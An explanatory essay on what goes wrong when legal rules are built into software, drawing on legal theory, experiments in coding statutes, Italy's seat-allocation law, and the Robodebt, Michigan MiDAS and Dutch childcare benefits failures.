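# What Goes Wrong When Legal Rules Are Built into Technical Systems

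## What does it mean to build a legal rule into a machine?

A built-in rule is a legal rule that a technical system applies without an official first looking at the case. The system either makes the forbidden act impossible or carries out the required act automatically. Examples include copy protection on films and e-books, filters that delete uploads from video sites, programs that move money on a blockchain, and some of the software governments use to grant or stop welfare benefits. Legal scholars have argued since the 1990s about how such rules affect law, while engineers and legislators have built many of these systems. Proposals to put legal limits into AI chips, models and agents would also create built-in rules.

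Speed limits show the difference between posting a rule and building it into a machine. A driver can go at 80 past a sign that reads 60, and she may not be caught. If the police stop her, she can explain that she was rushing a bleeding passenger to hospital, and if they fine her anyway, she can explain it to a judge. An engine limiter set to 60, with no override, stops her from going faster even in that emergency, and she has no fine to challenge in court.

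Speed cameras fall somewhere in between. Diver (2022), in *Digisprudence*, a book on what would make software rules legitimate, describes the camera as a device with three possible readings (below, at or above the limit) and two responses (photograph or do nothing). A clerk who sees that the photographed vehicle is an ambulance can still cancel the penalty, but somebody chose to keep that clerk, and the technology does not require one.

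### Where the idea comes from

In the mid-1990s, many early users of the internet believed that governments could not regulate it. Two American law professors replied that its technical design already regulated it. In *Lex Informatica*, Reidenberg (1998) argued that network designs, technical standards and default settings impose rules on everyone who uses a network, and that policymakers should understand these rules and encourage their use. Kaminski (2023) takes from the article the lesson that people and institutions outside the law create this kind of regulation, so anyone who writes law for technology has to deal with them.

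Most people still use Lawrence Lessig's scheme, in which four things constrain conduct, namely law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning the built world. Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, gives the example of selling pornography to children. Statutes forbid it, other adults shun the seller, the goods cost money, and a shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child. Online, that last obstacle disappears unless someone writes software to replace it. Code, by which Lessig means the software and hardware that make the online world what it is, therefore constrains conduct there as physical surroundings do elsewhere. Cohen (2023) calls the scheme a simple, flat taxonomy. The flatness is a drawback for understanding built-in rules, because one force usually works through another, as when a statute orders a manufacturer to fit a lock.

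Lessig's catchphrase "code is law" is now used to make two claims. His own was descriptive. In *Code version 2.0*, Lessig (2006) grants that code and law differ, but asks readers to ignore the differences for a while in order to see that software regulates and that somebody always builds it. On his account, the open questions are who builds it and with what values. He meant the claim as a warning, because he expected commerce and government together to turn the network into an instrument of control. Later, chiefly among blockchain developers, the phrase became a recommendation that whatever the program does should be accepted as the right outcome and no court should revise it. One can accept the first claim and reject the second. Lessig himself asked what checks and balances could restrain the people who write the code, which is hard to reconcile with treating the program's result as final.

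### What software does to a rule

Grimmelmann (2005), in *Regulation by Software*, argues that three traits together distinguish software from other ways of regulating, including architecture. Software is automated, so once the programmer has finished, it decides cases without further human involvement. It is also immediate, in that it prevents the forbidden act instead of punishing it later. Walls and locks share both traits, but software is also plastic, which means a programmer can implement nearly anything she can describe precisely. A speed bump slows every car, while a program could slow only red cars whose owners have unpaid fines, and only on certain days.

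The main consequence concerns the old distinction in legal theory between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 60 km/h, fixes the outcome in advance, while a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves a judgement for the case at hand. Grimmelmann argues that software can apply only rules. The programmer settles the response to every possible input before any case arises, so only the facts she thought of can matter. Facts that come to light afterwards cannot change what the program has already done, and if she regrets the result, she can change the rule only for future cases. Grimmelmann adds in a footnote that some legal "rules" are too vague for software to apply.

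He also holds that software has no separate stage of fact-finding at which people could exercise judgement. That is true of a password check, but less true of a benefits system into which a clerk types the claimant's circumstances, or of a device that relies on a sensor. In those systems, the judgement and the opportunity to lie move to the input. Machine learning is a further complication, because nobody writes out the criteria a trained model uses to sort cases, but there is usually still a sharp cutoff. *Code-Driven Law* (Hildebrandt, 2020) gives the example of an insurance contract in software that raises the premium when the car detects a certain level of fatigue in the driver. Someone chose that level beforehand, however subtle the detection is.

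Grimmelmann identifies three other consequences that are quoted less often. First, software can hide where the line between allowed and forbidden lies and who drew it, and even its makers may not know why it acts as it does. His example is the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers played worse chess than their program and could not explain its moves. Second, people cannot ignore software. Much law is not applied until one party goes to court, and neighbours or business partners often prefer not to invoke it, but a program applies its rule every time. Third, software is fragile, because attackers can turn it against its purpose and a single wrong bit can break it completely. From these traits he predicted that software would work well in online auctions and stock exchanges, where the rules are simple and well understood. He also predicted problems for digital rights management (DRM),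 the encryption and licence checks that control how people use a copy of a work.

Officials still have good reasons to want built-in rules. Using software to decide one more case costs almost nothing. Grimmelmann estimates that a computer that cost $1,000 in 2005 could carry out some hundred million billion operations in its working life. Software also treats identical inputs identically, and it does so at once. *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (Ződi and Bódig, 2025) explains that modern states find built-in rules hard to refuse because voters keep asking for protection, governments struggle to pay for enforcement, and technical fields develop faster than regulators' expertise. It is also difficult to defend rejecting a device that saves lives an inspector would not have saved. For example, a speed limiter that prevents a crash helps the person in front of the car more than convicting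 the driver afterwards would.

Prevention can make some mistakes harder to notice, though. A false positive is a lawful act wrongly treated as a breach, as when an outdated map makes the limiter hold a car to 60 on a road where the limit is now 100. A false negative is a breach wrongly let through, as when the limiter allows 60 past a school where the limit is 30. A driver whom the police fine by mistake gets a letter with a date and place to object, but a driver whom the car slows by mistake may never learn that a rule was involved. Preventive systems can therefore produce many false positives and few complaints.

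### Why the edges never quite fit

Better programming would fix some of these mistakes, such as the old map. Others come from the law's own language. Any general legal term has cases where its application is unsettled, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called open texture. His example was a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but the word "vehicle" alone doesn't settle whether it covers a bicycle or a child's toy car. Hart explained, in a passage Diver quotes, that lawmakers could specify every answer in advance only if the world had a finite number of features and they knew all the combinations. Diver argues that a program operates as if this were true. Its designer provides for conditions A, B and C. When D turns up, the program ignores it or handles it as one of the other three.

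The unsettled cases also change over time. Almada (2023), in *Regulation by Design and the Governance of Technological Futures*, considers a law that requires social media companies to remove hate speech automatically. Whether a post breaks that law can depend on whether it was a joke or a protest, and on what society finds tolerable at the time. A system that applies the law correctly this year could therefore misapply it in five years, even if its code stays the same. Translation into code is easier when a legal provision already has the form "if this, then that", as many tax and benefit rules do, and experiments in coding statutes have concentrated on such provisions.

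### Four ways to fail

Rigidity means the system gives the coded answer even where the law would allow an exception, a reinterpretation or a change. Diver borrows an example from the legal theorist Zenon Bańkowski, in which a library lends e-books that delete themselves on the due date. A student who fell ill before her exams loses a book that a librarian would have let her keep.

Some wrong outcomes are inevitable, so error correction matters a great deal. It covers everything people do to notice a wrong outcome, reverse it, compensate for it and keep it from happening again. Uncorrected error occurs when that process fails, for example when a program stops a pension because of a mistyped date of birth and the pensioner can find nobody with the power to restart it.

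Function creep is the use of a system for purposes beyond those that justified it, without a new decision of equal weight to the original one. For example, a city puts up cameras to collect a road toll, and the police later use them to trace drivers without anyone voting on the change. Plasticity makes this easy, since the new purpose may need only a new query on the old data.

The last failure, circumvention, means getting the forbidden result by breaking the control, avoiding it or feeding it false inputs. Drivers could rewire the limiter, buy an older car that has none, or fit larger wheels so that the sensor reads below the true speed.

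Fixing one of these failures tends to make another worse. An emergency override makes a speed limiter less rigid, but it lets impatient drivers get around the limit. Sealing the unit against tampering also keeps out mechanics who need to repair it. Judging a built-in rule therefore usually means asking which failure its designers accepted to avoid another, as well as how strong the rule is.

### Can law do without argument?

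A more basic objection is that something is lost even when the system works as intended. Hildebrandt's version starts from the fact that law consists of text, which can be read in more than one way. Someone accused by an agency can therefore propose a different reading, and an independent court must then choose between the readings and give reasons. Neither the legislature nor the agency has the final say on what the law means. A program cannot run on a text with several readings, so whoever writes it has to pick one, and the program applies that reading to everybody. Making, interpreting and applying the law become a single act, with no stage at which a court would naturally step in.

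Hildebrandt's second step is that programmers can draw only on the past. They add exceptions and sub-rules for whatever they can foresee, but events they did not foresee keep happening. She says such law "freezes the future". A contract may look clear until something happens that neither party imagined, and a judge can then interpret it reasonably in light of that event. To allow for this, a coded contract would have to stay open to challenge on grounds such as good faith or unreasonableness, which would bring back the vagueness that coding had removed.

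Diver calls code both more and less than law, because it can shape conduct directly but lacks the checks that bind a legislature. Someone who reads a statute can interpret, contest or disobey it because its words are separate from the conduct they govern. Software removes that separation. A parliament also answers to a constitution, while a private design team works behind trade secrecy. Diver therefore wants designers to meet standards of legitimacy before they release a program, including transparency about its purpose and a deliberate delay in which people can object.

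The argument is strongest where the stakes are high and the facts vary, and weaker where disputes are rare and expensive. A right to argue is most useful to people who can afford a lawyer, so a plain rule that applies to everyone may serve other people better than a flexible one.

Ződi and Bódig criticise Hildebrandt on other grounds, along with two British scholars, Roger Brownsword and William Lucy, who has written of the "death of law". They argue that all three compare code with a picture of law centred on disputes and judges, which fits contract, crime and personal injury. Much modern law, such as building codes, vehicle safety standards and professional licensing, already tells people in detail beforehand how to comply, and leaves little to dispute. Code takes this tendency further. But it is one mode of control among several and could not exist without property law, commercial law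 and regulators, and they judge the prospect of its taking over "premature at best". Law also still applies where code is strongest. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, requires platforms to give reasons for their decisions and to run a complaints procedure.

This seems right about the survival of law, but it does not answer much of the critique. Ződi and Bódig say that they set aside the risks to freedom and concentrate on how to frame them. They also concede that courts will have less influence over how the law develops where no one can commit a breach, that users of large platforms rarely encounter the state, and that nothing guarantees public authorities will keep control. The legal duties of the limiter's maker help the driver on the way to hospital only if they lead somebody to fit an override or to answer for its absence. Whether they do depends largely on which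 remedies work in practice.

### Three questions for every case

Legislation that requires a technical safeguard usually states the aim in general terms, and Almada argues that the designers then decide what those terms mean. On Almada's account, designers' arbitrary choices replace the arbitrary choices of officials that enthusiasts claim software removes, and designers face none of the procedures that give the public a voice in a legislature.

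Building a legal rule into a machine can change who is bound by it. Ződi and Bódig use Brownsword's example of a golf course that used to penalise players for driving carts off the path and now uses satellite positioning to keep them on it. The old rule addressed the players, whereas the new one addresses whoever controls the settings and the players only feel its effects. Someone who wants to complain about a built-in rule may therefore find that it was never legally addressed to her.

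Users normally cannot change a legal rule built into a machine, which is the purpose of building it in. The owner may be able to change it, or only the manufacturer, or a court may order a change that no one has the skill to make. Almada points out that systems in banking, healthcare and public administration can run for decades, still applying one designer's reading of a law that has since changed, and that the people who understood the code may have retired or died by then.

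## What changes when a statute is translated into code?

A rule built into software can misstate the law from its first day of use, because somebody has to decide what the law means before a program can apply it. Colorado's welfare software, the Colorado Benefits Management System, included a question asking food assistance applicants whether they were "beggars". The word appeared in no legal text or administrative guidance, according to *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024), which takes the case from a 2008 article by the legal scholar Danielle Citron. Whoever wrote the question had in effect added a rule to the food assistance programme.

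Investigators who find such a rule afterwards can usually only guess how it got there. Several researchers have therefore given the same law to multiple coders and compared their programs.

### How many offences is one speeding trip?

Programmers can translate the same speed limits into code that issues very different numbers of tickets. Speed limits should be an easy case, because both the limit and the speed are numbers and prosecutors do not have to prove that a speeding driver knew she was over the limit. In an experiment that Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti presented in 2013, 52 programmers, working without conferring, each wrote a program to find the violations in the same hour-long commute and issue mock tickets. The number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability*, an Oxford Uehiro Centre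 blog post on the study.

Programs that enforce the same speed limit can issue very different numbers of tickets for the same drive. Suppose a sensor takes a reading every second and the driver stays slightly over the limit for ten minutes. A program that treats each reading as an offence issues 600 tickets, while one that treats the whole stretch as a single offence issues one. If the programmer allows a margin of a few miles per hour, there may be no ticket. A traffic officer with a speed gun takes one reading and writes one ticket, so the legislators who set the limit had little reason to define where one offence ends and the next begins. That decision was left to the programmers, who had no legal training.

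They also had to decide how much speeding to tolerate. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), an account of the presentation, contrasts coding to the letter of the law, with a ticket for every violation, and coding to its intent, which lets minor violations go. The driving data supported some tolerance, because on hilly stretches the car went over the limit even with the cruise control set exactly to it. A strict program would have fined a driver who was doing all she could to comply.

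The researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who would agree if she could build in an exemption for herself. This is weak evidence about the quality of the code, since most people would probably refuse to drive under perfect enforcement of any kind. More usefully, the researchers concluded that choosing how much margin to give drivers means deciding what the law should be. They wanted someone with rule-making authority to make that choice and warned against leaving it to an outside contractor.

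### Would trained coders agree with each other?

People with both legal training and coding practice might be expected to do better. Alice Witt and colleagues in Australia worked with three research assistants who had both. The blogger gauntlet173, in *ICAIL 2021*, praised the study's design for giving the technology to legal experts and observing how differently they used it.

In the first week, the three coders separately coded the sections of the Australian Copyright Act that let people use protected works for research, criticism, parody and news reporting. In their coding language, a coder first names basic statements that can be true or false, such as "the work is a computer program", and then joins them into if-then rules. On average, two coders shared about 4% of their basic statements and none of their rules. At the start of the second week, the coders spent two hours agreeing on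 a shared vocabulary, then separately coded a different group of sections. This time, two coders shared on average about 58% of their basic statements but only 1% of their rules.

These figures exaggerate the disagreement because the researchers compared the coders' work by matching text, which counted two coders as disagreeing when they used different names for the same thing. One coder treated "research or study" as a single statement, while another split it into several. A coder can also write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or as two, with the same effect. After the researchers tidied up names, tenses and faulty rules, the share of matching rules rose to 17% for the first week and 39% for the second.

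Because there were only three coders and the sections changed each week, the exact percentages mean little. But most of the rules still didn't match after the tidying, and some of the remaining differences came from how the coders interpreted the law. If two agencies coded the same Act separately, an auditor would have to compare their programs rule by rule to find out which discrepancies mattered.

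### Does it help to put a lawyer on the team?

The usual advice is to pick a clear law and add a lawyer to the team. Escher and colleagues tested both parts of this advice by giving 15 teams up to five hours to turn an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into an online advice tool. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and the other six paired a computer scientist with a law student who had some professional legal experience.

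The excerpt lists debts that a person still owes after bankruptcy. They include debts from fraud, child support and similar family obligations, and student loans, unless repaying the loans would cause "undue hardship". Courts agree that the list applies to each debt separately, so someone who owes both child support and a student loan needs an answer about each. They disagree about what "undue hardship" means. Most federal appeals courts follow a three-part test, while two weigh all the circumstances and are more lenient.

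Only two of the 15 tools got the statute's structure right, even though the courts had settled that part. One came from the six teams with a law student and the other from the nine without. Several tools stopped asking questions once a user reported child support, so the user might never learn that bankruptcy could cancel her student loan. Others treated debts from fraud as forgivable if the debtor enrolled in school. One pair of programmers said this did not seem right but thought it was what the text meant.

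The law students made no mistakes when they discussed the law directly, and several explained the structure correctly, but much of this knowledge never reached the program. In most of the mixed teams, the law student gave the programmer an outline or flowchart to follow, which often omitted what should happen to a person with two kinds of debt. The programmers guessed, and then treated the outline as the authority. When one law student pointed out that the tool jumped to the wrong question, the programmer replied that any problem must lie in the questions. In half of these teams, the law student took no part in testing. In the mixed team that succeeded, the law student read court decisions aloud, asked what each program file did, and eventually wrote instructions in a form close to code.

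The phrase "undue hardship" caused a different problem. Six of the nine teams without a law student copied the phrase and left users to judge their own hardship. Two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one dropped the exception. All the law students recognised that the phrase was open to interpretation, but five of their six teams wrote tests stricter than the courts', and the sixth sent users to a lawyer. Many of the students replaced a "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people above it. One team asked users whether they would be unable to afford food, water or minimal basic necessities, whereas judges have allowed debtors the cost of a small pleasure such as television or a pet.

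The law students did this because they believed that computers need sharp categories, and the sharpest tests they could find were also harsh. They seem to have expected, as Grimmelmann argues, that software can apply only rules, and so they turned a standard into a rule before they wrote any code. The study covered five teams from one university, so it cannot show that coding generally makes law harsher. A sharp test can also be generous, and Escher and colleagues leave the question open.

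The participants were students with only a few hours, so the experiment resembles a weekend coding event more than the work of a tax-software company with decades of practice. More time and better lawyers would presumably prevent some of these errors, but not where the people in charge ignore the advice. This happened with Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme, whose developers chose a cheaper design over the standards that lawyers and officials had proposed.

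The makers of the faulty tools were also confident in them. Of the 19 computer scientists, 15 would have let court clerks record the tool's answer as the official outcome of a case. None of the six law students would. The two computer scientists who had discussed the law at length with their partners also refused.

### An election law with the order missing

Vague words explain only part of the difficulty. In *One Vote, Several Parliaments*, Coppola (2026) studied a provision of Italy's electoral law with no obscure words, and found that the votes cast in the 2022 general election can elect different deputies depending on how the provision is carried out.

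Italians elect 245 of their 400 deputies by proportional representation in 27 constituencies. The national electoral office first works out how many of these seats each coalition or separate party has won across the country. In 2022 the centre-right had won 114, the centre-left 68, the Five Star Movement 41, the alliance Azione–Italia Viva 21, and a linguistic-minority list one. The office then has to place the seats in the constituencies, each of which has a fixed number to fill. The law prescribes these operations for each constituency:

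1. Divide the votes by the number of seats, to find how many votes one seat costs.
2. Divide each party's votes by that cost, and give the party as many seats as the whole number in the result.
3. Give the seats left over to the parties with the largest decimal parts.
4. When giving out leftover seats, pass over any party that has already reached its national total.

A final check moves seats from parties that have ended up above their national totals to parties below theirs.

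The fourth operation causes the problem because whether a party has already reached its total depends on which constituencies the office has dealt with so far. The law does not fix the order of the constituencies or settle whether the office must finish one before starting the next.

Silvia Crafa of the University of Padua had earlier shown that the text allows at least three schedules. A programmer would most naturally complete all four operations in one constituency before moving on to the next. Italian officials instead give out the whole-number seats in every constituency, note once which parties have reached their totals, give out all the leftover seats, and rely on the final check to correct any excess.

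In 2022, the whole numbers determined 190 of the 245 seats. No party had reached its total at that point, so the official method did not pass over any party. Coppola ran the natural method on the constituencies in the order the official worksheets list them. In the first 25, the leftover seats went to the same coalitions and parties as under the official method. The 26th is Sardinia, where each of the seven seats required 89,075 votes and two seats were left over.

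| Party or coalition | Decimal part in Sardinia | Has it reached its national total, counting one constituency at a time? | Official method | One constituency at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre-right | 0.9611 | No | Gets a seat | Gets a seat |
| Five Star Movement | 0.6781 | Yes (43 seats, total 41) | Gets a seat | Passed over |
| Azione–Italia Viva | 0.3547 | Yes (21 seats, total 21) | No seat | Passed over |
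| Centre-left | 0.0062 | No | No seat | Gets a seat |

Five Star could exceed its total because the law passes over parties that have reached their totals only when assigning leftover seats, and Five Star kept winning whole-number seats. As a result, the centre-left wins a seat with the smallest decimal part in the whole election, which brings it to its own total of 68. The law tells officials to prefer the largest decimal parts. But in Trentino-Alto Adige, the last constituency, the method now passes over the centre-left's decimal part of 0.8562 and gives a seat to the centre-right for 0.0124.

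The final check then spreads the effect to Lombardy, which is split into several constituencies. Under the official method, Five Star finishes three seats above its total, so it gives up three there. The last of these, in Lombardia 2, passes to the centre-right and goes to Umberto Bossi, the founder of the Lega party. Under the other method, Five Star never received the Sardinian seat, so it gives up only two. It keeps its seat in Lombardia 2, and Bossi is not elected. Overall, changing the method replaces four deputies with four other people, although every party ends up with the same number of seats.

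Reversing the order of the constituencies replaces six deputies with six others. Coppola also tried 1,000 random orders and got 560 different outcomes. In 29% of the orders, one or two seats remained that no rule in the text could fill. Officials would presumably use a conventional order, so these figures show how much the text leaves open, not how likely any outcome is. The official method gives the same result in every order unless there is a tie. Crafa's remaining schedule resembles a 1993 electoral law. Applied to the 2022 votes, it leaves two seats unfilled, a defect that had already occurred in three real elections under the 1993 law.

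The program behind these results seems reliable. When it used the official method, its winners matched the real ones by name in 389 of the 391 seats it covered. A parliamentary committee put the other two seats under investigation in 2025, one of them because the official minutes contain two inconsistent sets of percentages. Coppola also randomly altered the vote counts 200 times, by as much as the known error in the data, and the results of the two methods differed by the same eight names every time.

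A lawyer could argue that only the official method is lawful, because an outcome that depends on an arbitrary order fits badly with the principle that votes count equally. Coppola accepts that a full legal analysis might well reach that conclusion. But the lawyer would be relying on the constitution, manuals and past practice, which a programmer working only from the provision would not see. Another article refers to the votes of all the lists, while the minutes show that officials count only the votes of lists that qualified for seats, so a programmer who followed the wording would get the official figures wrong.

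Legislation in New South Wales was similarly unclear about which transfer of votes counted as the "last" one, and the certified counting program used a faulty reading. Coppola cites an analysis showing that the faulty reading changed the result of a council election.

### The case for Rules as Code

People who favour coding the law can cite the Italian case as support. The gap existed before the software did. Officials had been choosing a method all along, and the choice became easy to see once Crafa and Coppola treated the law as a program. Their proposed remedy would only require parliament to amend the provision so that it prescribes the official method.

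This is a large part of the argument for Rules as Code, the practice of publishing an official machine-executable version of legislation beside the text. An OECD working paper, quoted by the law and computing research project COHUBICOL, presents the idea as a change in rulemaking itself, from the first draft to later revision. According to Coppola, the OECD reasons that everyone who needs a law in software now has to interpret it alone. That can lead to errors like those in the 13 faulty bankruptcy tools. With an official version, the government would make the interpretive choices once and in public, where people could object to them.

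Using code to test a statute is an old idea. In 1986 researchers turned the British Nationality Act into a logic program, which exposed its imprecisions, and the designers of Catala, a programming language for statutes, had a similar aim. Drafters can also do some of this testing before a law is passed. In *Jersey's project on parsing drafts for if-then structures for "Rules as Code"*, Waddington (2023) describes how the island's legislative drafting office set out to make the logical structure of its drafts machine-readable. Marking up a law this way would probably have helped the bankruptcy teams, most of which made mistakes about how the types of debt related to each other, and it would have left "undue hardship" for people to interpret. It might have missed the Italian problem, though, because a missing order usually shows up only when someone runs the law on real or invented votes.

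How much a government gains by removing an ambiguity depends on why the ambiguity exists. No Italian legislator can have wanted a seat in Lombardy to depend on the order in which officials reach Sardinia. But the vagueness of "undue hardship" lets a judge consider the particular debtor, which a precise definition would prevent. A drafter can use code to find a vague phrase and then decide to keep it, but a program has to return an answer, and this puts pressure on her to define the phrase, as it did on the law students.

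Researchers have become more cautious about translating statutes literally into code. *The Legislative Recipe* (Ma and Wilson, 2021) describes the basic hope as encoding statutes with mathematical precision, so that people get clearer answers to legal questions. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) finds that recent research questions literal translation and looks for ways of interpreting that bring code and law closer together. This concedes a good deal to the critics, because if coders have to interpret, the official code contains somebody's interpretation, which a court may later reject. A mistake in the official code would also spread further than one in a single firm's software, because every agency and company that relied on it would repeat the mistake.

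Translating law into code by hand is also slow. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) reports that an experienced coder manages four or five pages of law a day. It used language models to translate part of an Australian telecommunications code into formal logic. The results were promising, but the models' output varied even under settings meant to make it repeatable. Faster translation could let a drafting office generate many readings of a bill and look for where they differ, but it could also tempt an agency to install the first reading it gets.

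## What happened when software decided who was owed benefits?

Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on an interpretation of social security law that government lawyers had questioned before the scheme began. Between 2015 and 2019 it claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 welfare recipients without a proper legal basis. In the same decade, Michigan's unemployment agency and the Dutch tax authority accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, many of whom had made an honest mistake or no mistake. Judges, auditors and parliamentary committees later pieced together what happened in all three cases, and their findings help to separate what the law required from what the software did.

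### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Many Australian welfare payments depend on what the recipient earns each fortnight, while the tax office's income figures often cover a whole year. According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Robodebt scheme spread the tax office's figure evenly across the period it covered and compared the average with the income the person had reported to the welfare agency. If the average was higher, the agency treated the difference as a possible overpayment.

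An example with invented figures shows how averaging income can create a false debt. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight in the first half of the tax year, A$26,000 in total, and claims no benefits. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the second half and correctly reports no income. She owes the government nothing. But the system spreads her A$26,000 evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, so it records A$1,000 of income in each. If recipients can earn A$150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and lose 50 cents for each dollar above that, an income of A$1,000 reduces the benefit by half of A$850, or A$425. The system then calculates that she was overpaid A$425 in each of the 13 fortnights without work, a false debt of A$5,525.

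Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the scheme's data for the later public inquiry, wrote in The Conversation that people without standard full-time hours were unlikely to do so. Students were especially unlikely to, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. He had warned about the method in 2017, and told ANU Reporter that he had thought at the time "they can't possibly have done that".

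Recipients could correct the figure by explaining the discrepancy, but this was hard. The scheme covered payments back to the 2010–11 financial year, so a casual worker might need payslips from an employer she had left five years earlier. If she did not explain, the agency recorded a debt and could then take the money from her later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

In 2022 the government set up a royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence. Its report, which the Federal Court quotes at length, shows that the error came from the plan itself, not from a programming mistake. In late 2014 lawyers in the social services department advised that the statute required actual fortnightly income and that averaging might be inconsistent with it. A briefing in February 2015 told two ministers that the plan would need new legislation. By early March, the proposal going to cabinet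 said that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging and stated, falsely, that the method of assessing income would not change. The government promised that the budget package containing the scheme would save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from the scheme itself.

People outside the government noticed the problem fairly quickly. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the Australian financial regulator's summary of the inquiry, says that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The tribunal that heard welfare appeals rejected averaging in numerous cases, but each win cleared only that recipient's debt, and the agency kept using the method. The government stopped raising debts on averaging alone in November 2019, when it was about to concede a test case in the Federal Court. Lawyers filed a class action the same month.

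By then the government had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people. It agreed in 2020 to refund the money, and in 2021 it settled the class action for a further A$112 million. The royal commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These supported a more serious claim, that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government settled that claim too before trial, and the court approved the settlement in June 2026.

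The second settlement provides up to A$475 million in compensation, on top of the A$112 million. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people have registered for a share, and puts the scheme's total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion. That is well over the promised savings. Most people whose money the agency wrongly took can choose a fixed A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment of their losses. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a Robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to them. The administrator expects to make the last payments in July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

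### MiDAS and fraud by default

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which began handling unemployment claims in October 2013, made a different kind of mistake. It often identified overpayments correctly, but it had no way to determine whether the claimant had knowingly misled the agency, which is what a finding of fraud meant in Michigan. Claimants found to have committed fraud had to repay the overpayment and pay a penalty of two to four times that amount.

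The 2020 opinion of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* describes how the software reached such findings. The software first looked for discrepancies between employers' wage records and the claimant's account. According to an earlier opinion from the same court, the system spread a quarter's income over every week of the quarter at this step, a version of Robodebt's averaging. The software then sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 by post. If she didn't answer, it found that she had committed intentional fraud. Some of the multiple-choice answers produced the same finding, even if she also stated that she had not meant to give false information. If she did not protest within 30 days, the system demanded payment and could then intercept her tax refunds. The agency could also take part of her wages.

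Patti Jo Cahoo, who gave the case its name, had stopped claiming benefits in 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in 2014. She did not answer, and a year later it demanded that she repay US$7,095 in benefits and pay a US$28,380 penalty. She admitted deleting the agency's email alerts because she no longer claimed benefits. This was careless, but it was not evidence of whether she had lied in 2013.

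Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the software flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that a state review of some of them found 93% had been wrongly flagged. A court summary of *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), decided by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, puts the number reviewed at 22,000. The agency later re-examined every unappealed fraud case from the period. The results, published in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), allow a comparison between cases with and without a human investigator.

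| How the agency first decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The comparison suggests that the investigators made a difference, but it cannot show how much, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random and staff could apply the same decision rules as the software. A 44% reversal rate is also very bad for cases that involved a person.

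In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. A fraud finding added a penalty of four times the overpayment, so an innocent overpayment of US$1,000 became a debt of US$5,000. Appeals caught few of these errors because only 4,955 cases from the period went through the appeals process, about one for every thirteen that the agency later had to review itself. Claimants who did appeal usually won. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that judges upheld the agency's fraud findings 8% of the time, and that the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015.

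The project's consultants had advised that the software should only recommend a decision for an examiner to review. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's 2021 opinion in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the decision rules for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". In August 2015, after staff told the agency's director that the system was finding fraud too often, she had the automatic findings turned off. That November, the US Department of Labor formally concluded that the automatic findings broke federal rules. Michigan later passed a law against basing a fraud finding solely on a discrepancy identified by a computer.

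Compensation took much longer. In the federal case, the trial judge refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone affected, which left only four plaintiffs, each with their own history. The agency had sent each of them notices and allowed 30 days to object before it collected anything. In the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the majority held that no earlier ruling clearly made such notices unconstitutional, so the two remaining agency supervisors were immune from suit. The majority did not decide whether the notices were adequate.

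A separate case in the state courts went better for claimants. In December 2014 the agency demanded US$19,910 from Grant Bauserman, who protested in time. The agency still took his tax refund the next June, then declared its findings void in September and returned the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held for the first time that people can claim damages from the state for breaches of Michigan's constitution. The state agreed to pay US$20 million, and the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval in January 2024. Bridge Michigan reported that more than 3,000 people would share the money, after almost nine years of litigation.

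### How much of the Dutch affair was software?

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the ruinous sums that parents had to repay came from the legislation and from how the tax authority and the courts interpreted it. People often cite the affair as a disaster caused by an algorithm, but officials mainly used the algorithm to choose whom to check. The Dutch data protection authority found it discriminatory.

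Since 2005 the Dutch tax authority has paid parents an allowance towards childcare costs in advance and checked their entitlement afterwards. In 2004 the government's legal advisers, the Council of State, had recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the standard rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused. According to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the cabinet argued in effect that the benefits office had so many payments to make that it should operate like a machine. Parliament then passed the law without the clause, so legislators had chosen rigid rules before anybody built the risk model.

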